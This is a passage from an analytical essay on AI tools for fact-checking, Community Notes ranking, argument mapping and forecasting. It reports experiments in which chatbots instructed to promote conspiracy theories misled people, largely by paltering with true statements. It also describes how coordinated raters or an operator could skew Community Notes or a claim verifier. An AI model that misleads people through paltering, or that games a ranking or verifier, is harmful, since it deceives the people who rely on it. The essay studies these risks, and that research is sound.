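This gives *x* as about 7.9. Refusals therefore account for about 3.3 points of the reduction (7.9 − 4.6), and weaker arguments for about 4.0 (11.9 − 7.9). On this calculation, weaker arguments mattered at least as much as refusals, although Costello, Pelrine and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to refusals.

The model was still quite good at misleading people when it was trying to be accurate, raising belief by 7.9 points. It did this largely by paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. For example, a chatbot promoting the theory about aircraft trails could truthfully mention that some governments use aircraft to seed clouds for rain, without adding that this has nothing to do with the trails behind airliners.

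Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, was common even when the model was free to lie. In all three experiments, most of the claims GPT-4o made for conspiracy theories were accurate. Among the conversations that promoted a theory, the quarter with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 points with safeguards removed, 11.5 with the standard model and 5.1 under the truth constraint. These conversations were not a random sample, since some theories may be easier to support with facts, but they show that a model can mislead people without making many false claims.

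Results from the newer models suggest something similar. Gemini's claims in support of conspiracy theories were 89% false, compared with 82% for Grok's and 41% for Claude's. Yet Claude raised belief the most and Gemini the least. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this ranking would be surprising if false claims caused most of the persuasion.

A tool that checks claims one by one would therefore catch much of what Gemini did but miss much of what Claude did. To catch paltering, a checker would have to judge whether the argument as a whole supports its conclusion, taking into account what it leaves out. GPT-5.2 usually rejected the false conclusion instead of looking for true facts to support it, which suggests that models can make a similar judgment.

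The truth constraint also depends on who writes the instructions. The researchers added it themselves, and a propagandist would leave it out. It can help an honest company keep its fact-checker from making false claims, but it protects people from a dishonest operator only if the developer builds it into the model.

### Corrections, ratings and public posts

The researchers had an ethical duty to undo the damage, so they told everyone who had talked to a promoting chatbot that it had probably given them false information. These participants then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and the first chatbot's instructions and had to rebut each false claim. Afterwards, they typically believed the theory less than they had at the start.

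In the experiments, the correction came within minutes, from a model that had full information about what the first one had said and why. A person misled by a chatbot outside an experiment is unlikely to get such a correction. Because the corrections were immediate, the experiments also can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted. The effects of the 2024 corrections lasted at least two months. If false beliefs faded sooner, measurements taken right after a conversation would miss this advantage of true beliefs.

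People didn't notice at the time that the promoting chatbot was worse for them. They rated its arguments as stronger than the correcting chatbot's, said it gave them more new information, and found it more collaborative. Their trust in AI also rose more. However, in a pooled analysis in the same paper, ratings favoured the correcting chatbot, which is hard to reconcile with these results. If the results from the separate experiments are right, user ratings are an even worse target for training a fact-checker than the political experiments suggested. The chatbots also changed beliefs more, in both directions, among people who trusted AI more, so a fact-checker that earned its users' trust would also give a dishonest operator more influence over them.

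The posts people said they would write favoured the truth much more than their private beliefs did. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After conversations correcting the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Conversations promoting the theory had much less effect. The share willing to post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, it fell by 20.8 points.

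Costello, Pelrine and colleagues estimated that correction affected posts 28 times as much as promotion across all conversations, and about three times as much in those where the model complied. The smaller figure is more informative about persuasion because GPT-5.2's refusals almost cancelled out the other models' promotion effects, leaving the larger ratio with a denominator close to zero.

People may be more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can hurt their reputation. This would help explain why the difference appeared even among people whose private beliefs hadn't moved in the chatbot's direction. Such caution could also slow the spread of a false belief from someone a chatbot has misled to their followers. But no one actually posted anything, and someone who is cautious in front of researchers may be less so among friends who already believe the theory.

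## Which of these tools work without a model that writes?

The chatbots that talked people out of conspiracy theories found evidence, judged it and presented it in a single conversation. Fact-checkers can also do this work in separate steps. They notice a claim worth checking, see whether anyone has already checked it, find evidence, decide whether the evidence supports the claim, and explain the verdict. Most of these steps involve no persuasive writing. If narrow programs can do most of them, developers can improve much of fact-checking without making any model better at arguing.

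### Fact-checking, step by step

A classifier, a program that sorts or scores its inputs, can pick out claims worth checking. ClaimBuster, which researchers at the University of Texas at Arlington built in the 2010s, learned from sentences in US presidential debates that people had labelled by hand. It scored new sentences by how much they deserved checking. "Unemployment fell by two points last year" should score high and "I love this country" low, but the score doesn't indicate whether unemployment fell.

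The social network X now uses a similar classifier to decide which posts might need a correction. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a small neural network that takes in a post's likes and reposts, its author's record and a numerical summary of its text. In June 2026 it discarded 83% of the posts in X's largest feed of suspect posts, but kept about three quarters of those on which a volunteer's correction had succeeded. The feed contains only posts that users have already questioned in some way, so the system still relies partly on people to find suspect posts.

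A search program can match a claim to earlier fact-checks. It turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers, and looks up the closest fact-check. This is fast, and a person has already written the explanation. But it can't help with a new claim, and it can return the wrong fact-check when two claims differ in one important detail. For example, "crime rose in 2023" and "crime rose in 2024" get almost identical numbers, though only one may be true.

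The same kind of index can find evidence, but a claim often makes a poor search query. To check whether a minister doubled her own salary, someone has to think of looking up pay scales and the date she took office. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) still needs a model that writes to do this, but it uses a small one, Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. The model plans web searches, summarises the results, searches again if necessary, and gives a verdict. ClaimCheck reached 76.4% accuracy on AVeriTeC, a standard set of real-world claims, and beat earlier systems built on GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

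But small models need the evidence. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether four Qwen3 models could tell real academic citations from fabricated ones without searching. The 4-billion-parameter model called 95.9% of the citations fabricated and the 14-billion-parameter model 98.5%, with a median stated confidence of 95%. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, was no better. Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, did much better under the same conditions but still flagged 44% of the genuine citations.

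Once the evidence has been found, a small model can often judge whether it supports a claim. MiniCheck, a family of models from 2024, estimates the probability that a document supports a claim, without writing an argument. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared one version with GPT-4o on about 3,000 biographical claims that people had labelled. MiniCheck was right on 83.1% and GPT-4o on 84.3%, while calling every claim true would have scored 57.4%. MiniCheck was also much faster and cheaper.

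The gap is larger on harder material. *PremiseCheck* (October 2026) looks for factual errors in peer reviewers' comments by splitting each comment into premises and checking them. Replacing its usual verifier with a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck lowered its score from 63.0 to 54.0. Some premises depend on general knowledge, and MiniCheck can only compare a claim with the document it receives. But giving those premises back to the usual verifier raised the score only to 56.8, so most of the loss came from judging premises against the paper itself. MiniCheck scored higher, at 59.5, when it judged each comment whole.

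Specialised training can close some of this gap. *FISCAL* (2025) trained the same MiniCheck on synthetic financial claims paired with documents. On the project's own test, its F1 score rose from 67 to 86, compared with 90 for GPT-4o. F1 combines how often a model's positive verdicts are right with how many of the positive cases it finds. The gains on two other financial tests were smaller, at 11 and 8 points. Some newer small verifiers also write a little, such as those in *ThinknCheck* (2026), which set out their reasoning before each verdict.

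Narrow programs can do little at the last step, explaining the verdict. A verifier can highlight the sentence that contradicts a claim, and a matching system can link to an old article. That may be enough for someone who only wants the answer, but probably not for someone who already believes the claim, since fact sheets changed beliefs about the Trump and Kirk shootings much less than Costello and colleagues' chatbot did.

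### How Community Notes chooses what to show

Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, was designed to have volunteers write explanations and an algorithm choose among them. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading proposes a note, usually a sentence or two with a link to a source. Other contributors rate the note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X, then called Twitter, launched the system as Birdwatch in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted versions of it.

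If X simply showed the notes with the most approval, the larger political camp could get its own notes shown and keep out everyone else's. Community Notes instead uses bridging, which ranks content by its approval among people who usually disagree. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula with which X predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

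Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how much more generous than average this user is. The user's viewpoint, f_u, is a position on a line, and f_n is how strongly the note appeals to one end of that line. Their product is positive when the user and the note lean the same way. The remaining term, i_n, is the approval that neither generosity nor viewpoint explains. X's basic rule is to show a note if i_n is above 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that f_n must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

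The algorithm estimates each person's viewpoint from past ratings alone. It adjusts all the values together until its predictions fit the real ratings as closely as possible. People who rate notes similarly end up close together on the line. In practice, the line mostly follows politics, with the left at the negative end and the right at the positive end.

Suppose that 90 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 10 have a viewpoint of +1, that all are equally generous (i_u = 0), and that μ is 0.2. Everyone in the large camp rates note A helpful, and everyone in the small camp rates it not helpful. The values for note A must then satisfy:

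0.2 + i_A − f_A = 1

0.2 + i_A + f_A = 0

This gives i_A = 0.3 and f_A = −0.5. X wouldn't show note A, although 90% of raters liked it.

Now suppose that 70% of each camp rates note B helpful and the rest rate it not helpful. Both camps rate it the same way, so f_B is 0 and i_B is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. X would show note B, although fewer people rated it helpful.

The example leaves out a penalty that pulls every value towards zero so that a few ratings don't have too much influence. The penalty is equally strong for every note, but more ratings can outweigh it, so a good note with few ratings gets a low score. Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum for showing a note at ten ratings.

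This calculation doesn't check notes against the facts, so a false note that both camps liked would pass. The limited evidence on accuracy is reassuring. Miller and colleagues, who run Community Notes, cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues that found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate.

### Effect, speed and coverage

Notes seem to work when people see them. Miller and colleagues cite an estimate by Slaughter and colleagues that reposts fall by 46% after a note appears, and one by Chuai and colleagues that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and double the odds that the author deletes the post. Truong and colleagues, who don't work for X, describe the evidence as less settled, especially for the early stage of a post's spread and for posts by influential users.

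Most notes never appear, however. In the data that Selvam and colleagues used, which ran to January 2025, 60% of contributors' ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9% of the 1.85 million notes had helpful status. Another 4.0% had been judged not helpful, and the remaining 88.1% were still undecided. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours for the notes that X did publish, by which time most of a post's eventual viewers have usually seen it. They also cite a finding that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it.

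Some of the waiting notes had too few ratings, while others had plenty of support, but only from one side. Truong and colleagues simulated the system to measure how many helpful notes go unpublished. The algorithm failed to publish only 1.3% of them when every simulated rater rated every note, but more than 40% when ratings were as sparse and uneven as they are on X, even though all the raters were honest. These figures depend on assumptions about how people rate, but they suggest that the algorithm works well with enough ratings and that X often doesn't have enough.

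Coverage depends on volunteers too. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, points out that content in a language or on a topic without volunteer writers gets no check. Better ranking cannot fix this, because it can only choose among notes that someone has written.

### How Polis finds agreement

Polis, an online tool that governments and other organisations use for public consultation, applies a similar idea to opinions. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) groups Polis with Community Notes and the commercial tool Remesh because all three collect such a table and look for statements that otherwise dissimilar people endorse.

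Polis compresses the table into a map where each participant is a point and people who voted alike are close together, then divides the map into groups. To find common ground, it multiplies the groups' rates of agreement with each statement. If 90% of one group and 20% of another agree with a statement, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If 70% of each group agree, it scores 0.49. Because Polis multiplies rates, a group's size doesn't matter, and strong support in one group can't make up for rejection in another.

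None of this requires a program to understand or write a sentence, which is also the method's main weakness. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that Polis and Remesh can do little with the content of statements. Two groups might reject the same proposal for opposite reasons, and their votes would look identical. Polis also can't find an agreement that nobody has put into words. If one group wants lower speed limits and another wants fewer fines, both might accept lower limits with warnings for first offences, but Polis can't find that compromise unless someone proposes it.

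The results also take work to use. Revel and Pénigaud quote Polis's chief executive, who says conversations are laborious to moderate and the reports are dense. Language models can now summarise them, and Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has developed a tool for this. A summary saves officials from reading hundreds of statements, but writing one means choosing which disagreements to mention and how to describe them. Revel and Pénigaud treat models' ability to do this faithfully as an assumption that still needs testing. A model that goes further and writes the shared position has to produce text that people will endorse, which is much closer to persuasion.

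### Adding models that write

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that people and language models both submit notes to a single pool, and that only people decide which ones to show. X opened Community Notes to AI writers in September 2025. Anyone can run an AI writer, but it must pass automatic quality checks before raters see its notes. It can submit more notes per day if more of them succeed.

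Mantzarlis (2025), in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, reports that within about two months a bot called Zesty Walnut Grackle had published 1,143 notes, more than any other contributor. By June 2026 the largest AI writer was X's own Community Writer. Miller and colleagues report that it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed. They also report that the daily number of notes shown rose by 86% in the year after the launch. Other changes may have contributed to the rise, and X's own team did the measuring.

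Narrow programs handle several steps in the Community Writer, so it helps show which steps need a writing model. In four weeks, 682,889 posts entered its largest feed. The small classifier described earlier passed about 117,000. Two versions of X's Grok model researched these posts and drafted notes for about 77,000. A small text classifier picked the best drafts, and after further checks, mostly by language models, about 9,000 posts had a submitted note. X eventually showed notes on 946 of them. After submission, a simple statistical model used incoming ratings to delete notes that were likely to fail. Only the research, drafting and later checks needed a general model, but without drafts the narrow programs would have had no notes to select.

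Whether AI notes do better than human ones depends on the comparison. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* counted all notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied notes that Grok drafts and contributors help revise, a format X introduced in February 2026.

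| Analysis | AI notes shown | Human notes shown | Collaborative notes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | 18.0% | 8.9% | – |
| Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% | – |
| De and colleagues | 14.1% | 9.0% | 1.8% |

Li and Bakker's AI writer did worse than people on this measure largely because it started late. It received a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the rest.

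The advantage also varied with raters' politics. On the scale from 0 to 1, the estimated advantage of AI notes was 0.098 among raters near the centre, about 0.095 on the left and only 0.012 on the right. Li and Bakker's conclusion that AI notes appeal across the political spectrum is therefore true only in the weak sense that conservative raters liked them about as much as human notes and others liked them more.

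Speed has improved less clearly than volume. R Street found that AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours to reach a verdict and human notes 6.3, a difference that could be due to chance. By June 2026, the Community Writer was proposing its note first on 60% of the posts where someone else also proposed one.

The AI notes probably added coverage as well. In June, 42% of the posts with a visible note had only AI proposals. That figure may overstate the gain, because some volunteers may have held back when a good AI note was already there. Another 30% had only human proposals, so people were still covering posts that the models missed. The AI writers' greatest weakness is writing notes where none is needed. In Li and Bakker's test, raters who found fault with an AI note tagged it as unnecessary 37% of the time, often because the model had taken a joke literally, compared with 26% for human notes.

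Combining people and models more closely has worked badly so far. De and colleagues found that revision improved the collaborative notes, and 77% of the posts they covered had no other note. But the collaborative notes had a median of only 5 raters, compared with 23 for human notes, and those raters held more extreme views than usual. Another method, Supernotes, uses a model to merge several proposed notes into one. Its developers tested it on recruited participants rather than on X.

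These additions bring back some of the dependence that the original design avoided. X trained one of its two Grok writers on data about which notes people had found helpful, so that writer is trained to win approval. Bridging makes approval harder to win, because the model has to please people who disagree with each other. But in experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people barely noticed when a conversation partner was inaccurate, so raters on both sides could miss the same error.

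Li and Bakker's data suggest that AI notes won better ratings than human notes for reasons other than making fewer mistakes. Raters were more likely to praise the AI notes' sources and neutral tone, and the websites those notes cited also scored somewhat higher in independent ratings. Critics tagged AI notes as incorrect about as often as human ones (24% and 23%), though these tags are opinions and don't establish how accurate either kind of note was.

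Control over the writing has also become more concentrated. The news site Indicator objects that a project meant to empower ordinary users increasingly depends on a handful of hobbyists and researchers, whose bots favour particular languages and topics. X's own AI writer concentrates control further. There is little evidence yet that bots are driving people away. Indicator reported that monthly active authors fell 8.4% in 2025, but AI writers arrived only that September, and R Street found that the number of notes written by people stayed fairly stable through March 2026.

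### Turning a ranking to manipulation

People can also manipulate a system without writing anything. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, some raters marked down any note they thought good enough to publish. X's algorithm filters out raters who often disagree with the final verdict, which worked while these raters were rare. Once about 12% of raters consistently did this, their ratings changed the verdicts, so the filter no longer removed them, and the simulated system published none of the helpful notes.

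Coordinated raters might also get bad notes shown. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, so a group of accounts could pretend to disagree and then all support the same note. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, simulated this on real data. Fewer than ten such ratings could push up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold, though none of the very worst notes. X has since added a safeguard that recalculates each score using only ratings it asked contributors to give, and holds back a note if the two scores differ too much. The simulation covered only the core formula, and X's other defences would make a sustained attack harder.

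The company that runs a ranking can skew the results more easily, because it can change the formula. A one-line change could turn a system that finds notes both camps accept into one that promotes whatever one camp likes most. X publishes its code and data, so outsiders can look for such a change.

Someone who takes control of a ranking system can choose which existing texts people see. This gives them less power than redirecting a chatbot, which can also answer a reader's doubts and write a new argument for each person. The difference shrinks when the ranking system is connected to a model that writes. The Community Writer uses a small classifier to choose among drafts by estimating how well raters will receive each one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made Llama models more persuasive with a reward model that did much the same job, except that it predicted changes in belief. A classifier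 that writes no text can therefore make a writing model more persuasive if its developers train it to predict those changes.

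## Does mapping arguments require the ability to make them?

An argument map might put "The city should make buses free" at the top, with "Free buses would reduce traffic" below it as support and "The money would do more good if spent on extra routes" as an attack. Like the ranking systems behind Community Notes and Polis, a map can organise people's words without adding any. But a program that can identify which claims support or attack others already has much of what it needs to make arguments.

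In *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018) taught Princeton students to map the arguments in philosophy papers. Students grouped claims that support a conclusion only in combination and kept independent reasons separate. They used a dashed border to mark a premise that the author relied on but never stated. For example, someone who argues that free buses would reduce traffic assumes that some drivers would leave their cars at home if the bus were free.

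### The work of building a map

To build a map, a program has to find the claims and evidence, judge how they relate, merge those that make the same point, and notice what the author left unsaid. Researchers call the extraction of arguments and their relations argument mining. By 2021, IBM had trained classifiers for several of these steps, using BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models that are good at labelling text but not designed to write it. Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues (2021), in *Project Debater APIs*, give these results:

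| Step | Labelled training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find evidence on a topic | 200,000 | 95% of the 40 top-ranked sentences were correct |
| Decide whether an argument is for or against the topic | 400,000 | 92% accuracy |
| Match a comment to a point that summarises it | 24,000 | F1 score of 77 |
| Rate the quality of an argument | 27,000 | Correlation of 0.52 with people's ratings |

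The first result covers only the highest-ranked sentences, so it doesn't show how much evidence the classifier missed. The second is for an easier task than mapping, which also requires judging how any two claims relate. In *Can Large Language Models perform Relation-based Argument Mining?*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2024) found that existing classifiers judged these relations poorly. With suitable prompts, two general models, Llama-2 and Mistral, significantly outperformed the best of these classifiers across ten datasets. Newer tools have followed this approach. *IntelliProof* (2025), for example, uses a general model to score and explain the links between claims in an essay, and lets the user overrule it.

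Unstated premises are even harder for a classifier, because there is no sentence to label. A program has to write the premise, and the wording can help or hurt the argument. For example, "some drivers would switch to a free bus" is easier to defend than "most drivers would switch." A program that fills in premises is therefore doing a little arguing, even if it is only meant to describe.

Current models can draw well-structured argument maps, but the reasoning in them can still be bad. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 map its reasoning for 180 puzzle answers, including 60 wrong answers that they had told it to justify. Only 5 of the 180 maps had structural faults. But half of the maps for wrong answers drew a false conclusion from valid evidence, and 43% contained false or invented evidence.

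### A debating machine and its parts

Project Debater, which IBM started in 2012, shows how much a persuader can have in common with a mapping tool. IBM built it to win over audiences, who voted before and after each debate, and the side that gained more votes won. On 11 February 2019, it argued for preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021), in *An autonomous debating system*, point out that 79% of the audience already agreed with the machine's side, so it had 21% left to convince, while Natarajan had 87% left to convince. The machine did not win, and Nature Asia reported in 2021 that it had yet to win a debate.

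Project Debater mostly assembled its speeches from existing text. It searched about 400 million newspaper articles for sentences on the topic, ranked them by how likely they were to contain a relevant argument, and classified each as for or against. It then removed duplicates, grouped similar arguments, and fitted a selection into a template. It also collected claims the opponent might make, so that it could recognise and answer them. Across 78 topics, sentences from the articles made up 41.8% of its output. Another 27.0% came from a library of general arguments that people had written or edited.

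Most of these steps are also needed to build an argument map. In this case, persuading required the ability to map arguments, but the mapping parts could work without the speeches.

On 50 of the 78 topics, the average rater agreed that the machine had performed decently. Its opening speeches scored higher than those of other automatic systems, including a version of GPT-2, but lower than those of expert debaters. These ratings measured how good people thought the speeches were, not whether anyone changed their mind. Slonim and colleagues thought a single model was unlikely to manage a whole debate, so they built the system from many parts. General models have since proved much more capable than they expected, and were more persuasive than elite debaters in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues.

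IBM later offered twelve tools from the project and its follow-up work as separate services. One of these, key point analysis, summarises public opinion. It splits people's comments into sentences, selects some short, clear ones as key points, and counts how many other sentences match each one. IBM tried it on a survey that asked residents of Austin, Texas, what they would tell their mayor, and found that traffic congestion was one of the main complaints. The company also used it on more than 550,000 sentences from a survey of its own staff.

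The first version relied on a professional debater, who wrote 378 key points for *From Arguments to Key Points* (2020) without seeing the arguments they were supposed to summarise. Later that year, in *Quantitative Argument Summarization and Beyond*, Bar-Haim, Kantor and colleagues (2020) had a program select key points from the comments instead, and found that it performed about as well as an expert. With this method nobody has to write the key points, but each one has to be something a participant has already put into words.

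Key point analysis originated in debating, and this still affects which sentences it selects. The classifier that picks out good sentences was trained on people's judgments of whether each sentence would fit in a speech for or against the topic. A hesitant or clumsy comment is therefore less likely to become a key point, even if many people share the view. It can still be counted if someone else has expressed the same view more clearly.

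The summarising tool can also help write speeches. IBM's speech-writing service takes a set of comments and a choice of side, keeps the best arguments for that side, and runs key point analysis on them. It then turns the most common points into paragraphs. A user who chooses the other side gets the opposite speech. A city could use the same software to find out what residents think of a new road, or to argue for the road using the residents' own words.

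This supports the redirection claim even for a set of narrow programs, although such a speech can only repeat points people have already made.

### Letting a formula give the verdict

A general model can add arguments that nobody in a discussion has made, but it can also present them in whatever way will best persuade people of its own conclusion. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) let the model write arguments but use a fixed formula to determine the verdict.

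In the simplest version, the model writes one short argument for a claim and one against it. It then gives each a score from 0 to 1, based on whether the argument is accurate and how well it supports or refutes the claim. The claim itself gets a starting score *b*, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate. If *s* is the strength of the support and *a* the strength of the attack, the final score is:

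*b* + (1 − *b*)(*s* − *a*) if the support is at least as strong

*b* − *b*(*a* − *s*) if the attack is stronger

The system classifies the claim as true if the final score is above 0.5. In a deeper version, the model also writes arguments for and against each argument, and the system applies the formula from the bottom of the map upwards.

One of Freedman and colleagues' examples is the claim that it is a good idea to drink milk when you have a cough. The supporting argument is that milk is a traditional remedy, and the attacking argument is that no scientific studies have confirmed that it works. Suppose the model scores these at 0.7 and 0.9, and the claim starts at 0.5. The attack is stronger, so the final score is:

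0.5 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.4

The system calls the claim false. A user might object that a lack of studies doesn't show that milk fails to help, and lower the attacking argument's score to 0.5. The support is now stronger:

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.6

The verdict changes to true. Freedman and colleagues give a real case in which lowering a fallacious argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected a wrong verdict. But the formula works the same way when a user lowers a good argument's score because they dislike its conclusion.

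Freedman and colleagues prove that raising the score of an argument for a claim never lowers the claim's final score, and that raising the score of an argument against the claim never increases that final score. There is no such guarantee when a user disputes a chatbot's reasoning. However, a change may have no effect, such as when one argument against the claim already has a score of 1 and a user raises the score of another.

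The number of arguments matters as well as their quality. The formula combines two attackers with scores *v*₁ and *v*₂ into a single strength:

*a* = 1 − (1 − *v*₁)(1 − *v*₂)

Suppose the model adds a second attacking argument, that no clinical trial has tested milk on coughs, and scores it at 0.5. The combined attack is now 0.75, and the claim's score falls from 0.6 to 0.475, so the system classifies it as false again. But the new argument is almost the same as the first. A program that doesn't merge duplicates can change the verdict by repeating an argument. People in the persuasion experiments also responded to the sheer number of claims, so replacing a human judge with this formula doesn't remove that weakness.

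The method was about as accurate as asking the model directly. On 500 medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when it answered directly and 83% when it used the simplest version of the formula with its own starting score. But accuracy fell to 74% when the claim started at a neutral 0.5, so that the verdict depended only on the arguments. Much of the model's knowledge evidently went into the starting score. The model didn't explain that score, so users can see exactly how the formula reached its result, but not why the model found the claim plausible.

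The system doesn't build rapport or steer a conversation, and because a formula computes the verdict from the arguments' scores, a confident tone helps only if it raises a score. But the model still chooses the arguments and scores them. An operator who wanted a false verdict could tell it to write weak arguments for one side or to score the other side generously. Paltering could work too, because an accurate but one-sided argument might deserve a high score. Users can at least see the arguments and challenge them, which is harder when a chatbot mixes them into a long conversation, but they may not notice an argument the model left out.

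These systems depend on a model that can argue well for both sides, including the false one. Freedman and colleagues' instructions allow the model to decline if it finds no convincing argument. A model like GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, might therefore offer no arguments for a false claim. The verdict might well be right, but the model would have decided it by leaving out one side's arguments before the formula was applied.

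Later systems rely less on one model's choices. *MArgE* (2025) combines arguments from several models, so one model can supply what another leaves out. *GroundWork* (2026) extracts arguments from documents that the user uploads and links them to their sources. Its model returns items for an editable map, such as related evidence, instead of free text. The selection can still be misleading, but the user can look up the passage and read it in context.

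### Do maps improve judgement?

There is little good evidence that maps help people judge arguments. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies in higher education, calls robust evidence scarce and notes that researchers have run few large controlled experiments.

In an older study by Cullen and colleagues, 105 students took a 12-week seminar on mapping and then answered 2.6 more questions correctly on a test of logical reasoning from the US law school entrance exam. A comparison group of 56 students improved by only about 0.5. But the researchers couldn't assign students to the groups at random, and the comparison group had no equivalent training in analysing arguments. The seminar students also drew the maps themselves, with detailed feedback from instructors. If they benefited from doing this work, a program that does it for them might remove much of the benefit.

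In *Gotcha! Enhancing Argumentation as a Basis for Critical Thinking*, Crudele and Raffaghelli (2025) combined argument mapping with ChatGPT in university teaching. They cautiously report that mapping seemed to help students understand texts, and that AI could support critical engagement as part of a structured course.

Wang and colleagues tested ready-made maps more directly, in an experiment with 204 people. Participants answered a puzzle, read GPT-5.4's reasoning, and then gave a final answer. Some got the reasoning as a map, and others got it as organised text with the same content. In 5 of the 15 puzzles, the reasoning supported a wrong answer.

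On hard verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from clues, people who saw the model's wrong reasoning as a map followed it 19.9 percentage points less often than people who read it as text. Each person saw four cases of wrong reasoning, so that is about 0.8 fewer mistakes per person. Maps made no detectable difference on easy verbal puzzles. Across all the hard ones, including those where the model was right, people's decisions about whether to trust it improved by only 5.7 points, which could be chance. The benefit seemed to come mainly from people who enjoy effortful thinking.

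On visual puzzles, the maps made people's judgement worse. People who saw a map corrected the model's errors 23.3 points less often than those who read text. Wang and colleagues suggest the maps were too abstract to help people check the reasoning against the images.

In both kinds of puzzle, people were more satisfied with the format that helped them less, so a developer who chose between maps and text based on user preference would have chosen wrongly both times. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) more usefully tested whether people could identify the main point in several models' reasoning and where the models disagreed, but it had only 18 participants.

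Wang and colleagues' puzzles each had one right answer, and participants had no reason to prefer another. The researchers point out that real problems often involve ambiguity and trade-offs between values, which are harder to break into steps. Someone reading a map of a dispute over taxes might look only for the branches that support their own side, and the experiment can't show whether a map would make this more or less likely.

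## Can forecasting aids be trained on outcomes instead of approval?

Unlike a dispute over taxes, a question about the future often has one right answer. If a forecasting aid gives an 80% chance that inflation will be above 3% in December, the official figures will settle the question in January, whether or not the forecast convinced anyone.

Developers can train a forecasting aid on its accuracy, without asking users what they think of it. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an essay on how automated research could change tools for finding the truth, gives forecasting accuracy as an example of something relatively easy to evaluate. Forecasting aids therefore have the best chance of avoiding a training target that a propagandist would share.

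### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

(*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. As Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If that probability is *p*, the expected score is:

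(*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first part is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so exaggerating in either direction worsens the expected score. The second part is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove.

A forecaster is calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. But calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. If half the events in a set happen, someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't say which ones to expect. The Brier score rewards both calibration and telling likely events from unlikely ones.

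Suppose two advisers each assess the same ten product launches. One gives a compelling presentation and says each launch has a 95% chance of success. The other mumbles that each has a 70% chance. Seven launches succeed, so their average scores are:

Compelling adviser: (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.95²) / 10 = 0.27

Dull adviser: (7 × 0.30² + 3 × 0.70²) / 10 = 0.21

The compelling adviser did worse than someone who said 50% every time, but a client choosing between them before the launches might well have hired the compelling one. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that words such as "absolutely" and "definitely" partly explained why a Claude model persuaded people better than humans who were paid to persuade. Training a model to change beliefs can therefore reward unwarranted certainty, which training on Brier scores penalizes.

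### From a question to a probability

Halawi and colleagues built an early forecasting system that came close to the accuracy of a human crowd. The models it used are now obsolete, but newer systems follow much the same steps.

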